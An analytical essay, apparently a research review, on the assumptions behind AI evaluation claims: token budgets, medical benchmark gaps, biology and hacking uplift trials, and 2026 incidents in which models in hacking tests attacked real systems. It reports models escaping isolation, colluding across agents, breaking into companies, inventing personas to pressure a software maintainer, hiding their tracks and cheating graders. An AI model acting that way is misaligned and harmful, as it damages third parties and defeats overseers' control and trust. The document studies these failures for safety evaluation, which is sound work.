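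Falling token prices have a similar effect. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. Its hypothetical example was a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points each. Each time the price of tokens halves, an attacker with a fixed amount of money can buy twice as many. After two halvings, a developer that had left a 10-point safety margin for that attacker would have none left.

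Sometimes the developer changes the model and keeps the name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. The earlier one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, and the later one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, this difference could easily be luck. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim that Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower would therefore have become false without a new product launch.

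The forecasts developers might use to decide how soon to test their next model also go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. A company that thinks its models will become dangerous when their time horizon is four times longer, which takes two doublings, would have expected to have 16 months under the first estimate and about 9 under the second.

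An expiry date should therefore come with a list of events that end the claim early, such as a new version of the model, a large fall in prices, or a scaffold that does much better on similar tasks. If people can already download the model, the expiry date can only serve as a warning.

### Would a real attacker try this hard?

One objection to testing this hard is that it measures a threat that doesn't exist, because no criminal has unlimited money, a team of specialists and a copy of the model with its refusals trained away. OpenAI makes a similar point about safeguards, warning that testers with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. The simulated networks in AISI's tests also had no active defenders, so a high score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-run bank.

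The objection is a good one against unlimited effort, but current tests often involve far less. The extra successes in AISI's tests cost less than $60 per attempt, and Wei and colleagues spent less than $36. In lecture slides published by Stanford (2026), Brown puts the usual budget for a safety evaluation at under $100 and notes that a state could easily spend $10 million.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposes plotting performance against computing power instead of giving one number, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same. Readers can then look at the low end of the curve to see what an amateur might achieve and at the high end for a well-funded group. This answers the objection for misuse, because the testers no longer have to choose one attacker, but not for a model acting on its own.

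No developer will spend $10 million on each test task, so estimating performance at that budget means extending the curve far beyond the data. A straight line from $100 to $10 million could be badly wrong if the model's score levels off at $1,000 or the model finds a new approach at $100,000. The projection is still more informative than assuming that the score at $100 is the highest anyone could get.

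### How much effort is enough

Wei and colleagues suggest that testers keep adding attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and then show that it has stopped. AISI is working on a similar check, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", for whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

A flat curve is good evidence that the model has reached its limit only if the test allowed it to keep going. The score may have stopped rising because of a limit on turns or time, or because the scaffold lost important information, so the testers should try at least one other set-up before they draw that conclusion.

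Some curves don't flatten at all. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as nearly flat if it was rising by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, the curves for all ten models were still rising faster than that at 50 million tokens. The budget then has to come from the threat model. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, which can help in choosing it. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any success, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already failed. An attacker who cares about money would choose the budget where this cost is lowest, while one who needs to get into a particular network might spend well beyond that.

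The most useful experiment would test whether short runs can predict the results of long ones. Researchers could run many models with up to 5 million tokens, publish a forecast for 50 million, then do the longer runs. METR points out that an agent may choose a different strategy for a day's work than for a week's, so researchers would have to tell the model its budget each time. Developers could do only the short runs and add a small margin if the forecasts were usually within two or three points. If the forecasts were often 20 points too low, developers would have to do the long runs or stop claiming that the model can't do the task.

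## Who uses the model

What people get out of a model depends on how they ask and what they do with the reply. Twenty attempts at a problem, for example, are of little use to someone who can't tell which one worked. Most tests don't include users. A specialist writes the question, the model answers it, and a grader scores the answer. To apply that score to real use, testers must assume that other people would ask equally good questions and make equally good use of the answers.

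### Medical advice with and without people

Bean and colleagues tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). Members of the public read a medical scenario, then tried to name the condition and choose a "disposition" (what the patient should do next, such as treating themselves at home or going to hospital). Only some participants could talk to a language model. The researchers also gave models the full details in a single message and scored the replies.

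Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, give these results from the trial:

| | Model alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named the condition | 95% | 34% |
| Chose the right next step | 56% | 44% |

The people who used a model did no better than those who had none.

The 61-point gap that people usually quote is in the first row. The gap in the second row is only 12 points, partly because the model alone was wrong almost half the time. The second row matters more for someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

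The participants were also standing in for real patients, using scenarios that doctors had written. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario could include, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The trial is much closer to real use than a test without people, but it doesn't show how often real patients get the right answer.

### Where the 61 points went

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to estimate how much each difference between the two settings contributed. They started from the model's score of 95% and changed one thing at a time:

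1. They replaced the doctors' questions with questions that ordinary users had written, still in a single message. The score fell to 83%, so they attributed 12 points to the wording.
2. They then used back-and-forth conversations instead of single messages. The score fell to 64%, which gave another 19 points.
3. People using the model scored 34%. Raman and colleagues attributed the remaining 30 points to what people did with the model's answers.

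In their notation, the gap between deployment performance R_D and benchmark performance R_B is roughly the sum of the effects Γ of each assumption:

R_D − R_B ≈ Γ(wording) + Γ(conversation) + Γ(people's decisions)

34 − 95 = −12 − 19 − 30

The first two effects come from comparing sets of model replies. The third is what was left over, so it includes anything those comparisons missed. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the 30 points as the effect of whether patients follow the model's advice. But the trial scored whether people could name the condition afterwards. Someone might have misunderstood a correct diagnosis, or seen it in a list of four and picked another, without rejecting any advice.

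The order of the steps also matters. If Raman and colleagues had switched to conversations before changing the wording, they might have got different figures from 12 and 19, although the total would still have been 31. They present the split as an illustration from one study and don't expect the same numbers elsewhere.

The split is still useful because it shows which problems a better benchmark could fix. Raman and colleagues distinguish task assumptions, which researchers can check with conversations alone, from outcome assumptions, which require data on what happens afterwards. A benchmark with realistic conversations could account for the first 31 points, but the other 30 require observing people. In another study they discuss, health workers liked the notes that a model helped to write, so a benchmark that scored their opinions wouldn't have shown that the model didn't help them test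 the patients who needed it.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a short form called a BenchmarkCard. It records who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the information needed to answer it, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether its answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the benchmark measures. Someone who wants to deploy a model then notes whether each condition holds in their setting. A designer fills in a BenchmarkCard once and anyone can reuse it, whereas STREAM and similar standards describe the tests of a particular model.

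When Raman and colleagues filled in a card for the medical trial, four of the five conditions failed for patients using a chatbot. The fifth, that the model gets all the information it needs, held only partly, because patients may leave out details or get them wrong.

Their second proposal, staged evaluation, puts the cheaper checks first. After comparing the card with the planned use, the deployer collects some real conversations, measures how far the score drops, and improves the model if the drop is large. It then ranks the outcome assumptions and runs behavioural studies or randomised trials on the most important ones. It can also change the product to make an assumption true, for example by reminding patients to follow the advice.

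Raman and colleagues expect critics to object to the cost, and reply that a few samples from the deployment setting are enough to check task assumptions. This seems too optimistic. Their formal check is a statistical test of whether benchmark conversations and real ones come from the same distribution, and with few samples such a test will often miss a real difference. They do warn that passing the test isn't sufficient. A developer with a new product has no real conversations to sample, so it has to run a pilot, or use logs from an older product and assume that the users are similar. Nobody has yet shown that BenchmarkCards improve decisions about deployment.

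### Trials with amateur biologists and hackers

Testing a model on medical tasks without users makes it look more helpful than it will be. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same omission can make the model look more dangerous than it will be when an amateur uses it. Researchers check this with human-uplift trials, which measure uplift as the difference in performance between people who have a model and people who have only the internet or other ordinary resources.

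Three trials were much larger than earlier ones, which often had ten or fewer participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people biology problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had people work in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported a hacking trial run at the research organisation RAND for AISI.

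| | Computer biology (Zhang) | Laboratory (Hong) | Hacking (Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 biology novices, 47 of them with technical backgrounds and programming experience | 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience in the main techniques, mostly undergraduates | 157 people, from novices to technical users |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to eight hours |
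| Models | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and others |
| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off | On |
| Main result | Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% | 5.2% finished the core tasks with a model and 6.6% without | Mostly no significant uplift |

Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold in the study by Zhang and colleagues. They describe the result as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign in their writing of trouble with the safeguards.

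As in the medical trial, people using models often scored lower than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices beat every model, but a few participants had found some of its questions online.

### Why the laboratory trial found so little

Laboratory work involves skills that are hard to learn from text, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial by Hong and colleagues also had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%.

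Other measures suggest a small benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of people without models. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is good evidence against a tenfold uplift from those models, but it is consistent with both no uplift and a doubling.

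The models were also wrong about things they could have worked out from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 12/29, or 41%, and poor lab work explains fewer of the failures than the original count suggested.

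A better chatbot would help if novices failed because of bad advice, but not much if they failed because they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but this hasn't been tested yet.

Almost nobody in RAND's hacking trial, which ended in January 2026, completed the harder attacks. The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

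The retest changed both the software and the model and included no novices, so its result still depends on the assumption that an amateur could install the program and notice when it got stuck. That assumption is much weaker than the one the first trial tested, that an amateur could carry out an attack by following a chatbot's advice. Within about three months, the participants' lack of skill was no longer much evidence of safety on these tasks.

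### Do these novices stand for attackers?

Developers often don't specify which attacker they assume will use the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve companies' safety policies. Magic gave the most detail, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either hacking or weapons. The paper proposes specifying an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

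The people in the laboratory trial were worse off than a serious attacker in some ways and better off in others. They had 156 hours, couldn't study at home, and couldn't message anyone for help, while an attacker might have two years and a friend with a biology degree. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to build or get into, and they practised separate tasks rather than carrying out a whole project. Nobody knows how these differences add up, so it isn't safe to treat the result as an upper limit.

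Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Some people in the computer trial had experience testing models or writing prompts. In the laboratory, everyone had four hours of general training. Even so, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Most of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed wanted participants in such trials to have AI training or experience if the aim is to measure a model's maximum capability.

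A bigger problem is that novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. RAND's data are weak evidence against this, since novices gained 18 percentage points on the easiest attack and technical users gained 5. But the group that gains most isn't always the most dangerous. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 4% and an expert's from 40% to 50%, the novice's chance quadruples, but one expert is still more dangerous than ten novices.

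Real cases support testing skilled users too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its biology cases involved scientists who hid the purpose of their work and got around regional blocks, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* in The New York Times. Anthropic was unsure of the scientists' aims, and the cases it caught may not be typical. In a passage quoted by WDBO, Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its 2025 models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. It had been confident that those models couldn't give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, but it "cannot make that same assurance" for current ones.

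Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with Kimi K3 in a trial where novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, though it acknowledges that the trial had few participants, one major outlier and no laboratory work. The small sample and the outlier are reasons to leave the question of uplift open.

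### One failure in a million conversations

For a propensity claim, the number of users matters as well as who they are. Suppose a model encourages a user to stop taking an essential medicine in one conversation per million. The chance that 10,000 test prompts reveal the problem is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If people then have a billion conversations with the model, the expected number of cases is

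1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

Testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. If they see no failures in 10,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (the 95% upper bound), or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

These calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will type, which they rarely are. The failure might happen only with one kind of user, such as people in a manic episode. If these users account for one conversation in 1,000, and the model fails in one out of 1,000 of those conversations, the overall failure rate is one in a million. Testers who write 10,000 prompts without thinking of such users will probably never see the failure, but they should see it about ten times if they write every prompt the way such a user would.

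Knowing who uses a model can help testers find failures more than running a hundred times as many prompts would. But this works only for groups that the testers think of and can imitate well. To estimate how many people a failure would affect, they also need to know how common the group is.

### Could developers test their assumptions about users before release?

Time is one obstacle. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted between trials. This would suit a model whose developer can tighten its safeguards later, but not one whose weights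 are public. RAND's retest also suggests that six months may be too long a gap for hacking.

Some researchers doubt that a trial should try to produce a single number. After a pilot with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends describing in detail how people's behaviour changes when they have a model, without aiming for statistical power. Such detail was useful in the laboratory trial, where the transcripts revealed the wrong fragments, which did not show up in the success rates. But a developer deciding whether a model crosses a threshold still needs an estimate of the size of the effect.

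For ordinary use, the most direct check would be to compare forecasts with later results. Before releasing a medical chatbot, a developer could publish two predictions of how often users will correctly identify their condition, one from testing the model alone and one from a trial with a few hundred recruited people. After release, the developer would follow a sample of consenting patients until a doctor diagnosed them, then compare each diagnosis with what the patient believed after using the chatbot. If the trial predictions for about ten products were usually within five percentage points of the actual rates, developers could rely on such trials. If the predictions were often off by 30 percentage points, developers would have to release the product to a small group first and measure the results there.

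Nobody can run that comparison for bioweapons. Researchers could instead repeat the laboratory trial using current models with novices, biology graduates, and novices who have had several weeks of practice using AI. They now know that about 7% of novices finish the core tasks without a model, so a trial of the same size would have a good chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points. If all three groups gained about the same, it would matter less whom a developer recruits. If the graduates gained far more, a trial with novices alone couldn't support a claim about skilled attackers.

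## When the test environment was not what testers believed

In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AISI each discovered that AI models had attacked real computer systems during hacking tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text called the flag. The testers had switched off the filters that block hacking in the public products, as is usual in capability tests. They thought this was safe because they expected the models to attack only simulated targets.

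### Anthropic's models were online by mistake

Some of Anthropic's hacking tests come from Irregular, the security company that worked with AISI on token budgets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

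In the case with the most serious impact, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. It attacked the same company in four runs. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then worked out that the company was real and stopped.

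Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but they missed this one because the site was little known. Even a perfect check would go out of date, since people register new domain names every day, so Irregular now thinks testers should check again before each run.

Other Irregular customers besides Anthropic were affected. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests after being told they couldn't, and that one had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies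 in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Irregular wrote that the incidents its customers later disclosed all stemmed from the same issue, but it didn't name the customers.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic started looking for such cases and stopped all its hacking tests. It found the three cases the next day. By July 30 it had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

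In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. The first search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, so it depended on the assumption that the agent would find them all.

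Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases, but no others as severe.

Finding all four known cases is some evidence that the method works, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such cases would catch all four about 5% of the time, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search may have found them more easily than it would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

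### AISI left the connection on deliberately

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

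Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 in which AISI used Mythos 5 (21%), and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

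The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to track the test as it ran.

### OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated". Unlike in Irregular's tests, where a connection had been left open, the models found a way past the controls, apparently to help them cheat on the test.

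A later technical report by OpenAI shows that this was not the first time:

- **May 26:** By this date, models in training had got onto the internet through the same internal service. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw some of this disallowed access.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **July 5:** After the service crashed, OpenAI found that models had taken control of it. It took the service offline, made some fixes, and resumed hacking tests on July 7.
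- **July 8:** Models reached the internet again.
- **July 11 to 13:** They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and, among other things, downloaded four private code repositories.
- **July 17:** Hugging Face had announced the break-in the day before, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **July 20:** OpenAI realised that the attacker was probably its own models.

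The models were also supposed to be isolated from each other. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the models' behaviour. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

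### What each tester had assumed

| Tester | Assumption | Where the tester stated it | Who could have checked it | How long it was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The models can't reach the internet | In the prompt | Anthropic and Irregular | In some tests, from January or earlier until July 23 |
| AISI | The models will use the internet only to get tools | Partly in the prompt, which listed systems in and out of scope but gave no rules for using the internet | AISI | Known activity lasted three days, but the judgement behind it was older |
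| OpenAI | The models can't get past the network controls or contact each other | In the design of the test environment | OpenAI | At times between mid-May and July 20 |

Anthropic stated its assumption that the test machine was disconnected from the internet only in the prompt to the model, and apparently neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked the prompt against the actual network. Anthropic listed several checks that might have caught the problem, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live, and reading more transcripts afterwards. Either company could have done these checks, but neither did them well enough. Irregular now plans to agree on each test's "setup, assumptions, and parameters" with its customers in writing, which suggests that they had no adequate shared record before.

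AISI had reasonably judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also hadn't been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive strangers. The network matched AISI's description throughout, so inspecting the machines would not have revealed a problem.

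OpenAI's assumption was partly circular. The environment was isolated only if the models could not hack their way out, and OpenAI was running the test to find out how well they could hack. A developer can avoid this circularity only with controls that would hold against a much stronger model than it expects, or with monitoring that catches the model if those controls fail.

### The tasks were sometimes impossible

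In several of these cases, testers had also assumed, apparently without stating it, that the model could finish its task by the intended route. Anthropic's internal research model was still working on its target when the target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model looked elsewhere only after that. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

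At AISI, mistakes in some prompts led the model to conclude that the exercise had no solution within the permitted scope. These mistakes can't fully explain its misbehavior, because it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Some ExploitGym tasks were impossible too, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI also traced the first attempt to get out, on May 8, to a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the model couldn't open.

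Testers can check this assumption more easily than most. They can have a person or another program complete the task by the intended route before the test, and confirm that the target stays up for as long as the model may work. They can also give the model a way to stop. When Anthropic replayed part of the internal model's run, it added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that instruction, the model always gave up within four turns of the target shutting down.

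### What this does to the scores

Suppose a model report states that a model solved 40% of hacking tasks without internet access. A careful reader would expect attackers with internet access to do better than 40%, and would want a safety margin to cover the difference. If the test machines were actually online, the 40% may already include some of the benefit of internet access, in which case the reader has counted it twice. Because the report misdescribes the test, the reader can make this mistake even if they correctly predict how the model will be used.

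Internet access could make the score too high or too low, because a model may find tools or published solutions online or may waste its time there. Mythos 5 spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to publish its malicious software, and the session timed out while it was preparing another package. If the graders counted this run as a failure, that result shows little about whether Mythos 5 could have broken into the simulated company.

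ExploitGym also has a scoring problem. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They did not use this method because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the cheat would have worked. The score therefore depended partly on what the agents believed about the scorer. One way to detect this kind of cheating is to include impossible tasks, since a model that passes one must have cheated, unless the task was possible after all.

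Contact between agents also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The single GPT-5.6 Sol run on AISI's list involved a login token that another company's agent had left in public. The rates of 9 in 43 and 1 in 35 are therefore less certain than they would be if the runs had been independent.

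The effect on Anthropic's average scores is probably small. The four cases involved seven runs, and Irregular puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But these figures count only attacks on real systems, not runs in which a model quietly looked up a solution. Models often look for shortcuts. In July, before its own incident, AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. To correct a published score, a developer would have to find every run that used the connection and rescore the test without them.

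The incidents also provide evidence about real-world hacking ability that had been hard to get from simulated tests. Hugging Face was a working company with its own defenders, and OpenAI concluded that the hacking abilities seen in tests carry over to real systems. The incident in Irregular's test is much weaker evidence, because the website lacked several common protections and Irregular thinks most frontier models could have exploited it easily.

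### Careless testers or misaligned models?

Anthropic at first considered its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been told to attack a target and that everything was simulated, and they were given no limits on where to look. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website isn't proof that a target is real. None of the attacks would have happened if the machines had been offline, as intended.

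By September, Anthropic still blamed the open connection, but it had also found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, where the models explained away signs that their targets were real. The other was recklessness, where they kept pursuing the task even though it might cause harm. Anthropic regretted its July claims about what Claude had believed, because it had based them only on what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

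The strongest evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's earlier actions, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled such results as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went beyond its intended environment in about 45% of replays, the same as before. If an honest mistake about the environment had been the only cause, the added evidence should have lowered that rate.

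A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In many real tasks, a model has to keep following its initial instructions for hundreds of turns.

Other results favour the operational reading. Mythos 5 never published its software on a system when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The internal research model rarely repeated its decision to stop, which had at first looked like the best evidence of good alignment. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions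 only 5.5% of the time.

AISI's case is harder to blame on careless testing. The models had legitimate internet access, and according to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks they could attack. Nobody had told them that a software maintainer was part of the test. AISI still accepts that its set-up contributed, and it cannot be certain when the model understood that its actions were real. AISI later replayed the scenario, which provides some evidence on that question.

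OpenAI describes its models' behaviour as misaligned, but says it occurred in a rare combination of circumstances that included impossible tasks and encouragement from other agents. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, in some cases because the training rewarded it. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions. A propensity measured in one of these settings is therefore weak evidence of the propensity in the other.

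Operational mistakes explain how Anthropic's models came to be online, and misalignment helps to explain what they did there. The two explanations can't be separated this way in OpenAI's case, because the models' own behaviour defeated the isolation. A developer that fixed only its network would still have a model that ignores evidence of harm, and the problem would recur the next time a control failed. Anthropic's newer models seem to have improved but still have this problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

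### What the testers changed

For "several weeks", Anthropic stopped outside groups from running hacking tests on its unreleased models. Reuters reported on August 31 that these tests had resumed. The company now monitors tests as they run, has strengthened its test environments, and sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also added a test that reproduces the original mistake, a misconfigured exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. Its earlier alignment tests had not included a case like this and had not revealed misalignment this severe.

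OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and at first cut off all outbound network access from the environment. By July 25 it had stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. Its longer-term plan includes regular automated attacks on its own defences, to check that they still work after other parts of the system change. It also promised to review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and conditions for stopping a test.

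AISI announced three changes in its incident report. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, new monitoring will be able to block actions during a run, and extra checks will confirm that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI's October 1 update, described the security changes it had made since then and the work that remained.

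Outside review has been narrower than these plans. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at transcripts from July 7 to 13, and the scope of their review excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's planned fixes. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They took no payment and reported that, apart from what they noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic has given METR broader terms for reviewing its own four cases, including an initial period of eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for staff to share confidential information. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident.

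Irregular argues that removing internet access makes some attack scenarios less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Testers could reduce this problem by providing a stored copy of the tools and websites an attacker would probably want, but this assumes they have thought of everything useful. They could check that assumption by running a few harmless tasks with the stored copy and again with a closely watched live connection. If the scores differ by ten points, results from the restricted environment need a margin of at least ten points, and scores from before and after the restriction aren't comparable, even if the test's name hasn't changed.

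## Monitoring, safeguards and models that notice tests

The July incidents happened on test machines, which testers could have inspected before each run. Developers also make claims about models that staff, contractors and customers use. These claims assume that the safeguards and monitoring they rely on are running wherever people use the model, and that the model acts the same when it thinks nobody is testing it. Both assumptions are harder to check than the setup of a test machine.

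### Which conclusions depend on safeguards

Every three to six months, Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report that rates the catastrophic risks from all its models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, from February 2026, dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Risk | Rating | What Anthropic relied on |
|---|---|---|
| The model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous, consistent goals; alignment audits; internal monitoring and security controls |
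| The model automates research and development | Very low | The model is far from able to do this |
| Someone uses it to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers, repair of known ways around them, vetting of exempt users, protection of the weights |
| Someone uses it to make a new type of weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model isn't capable enough to help |

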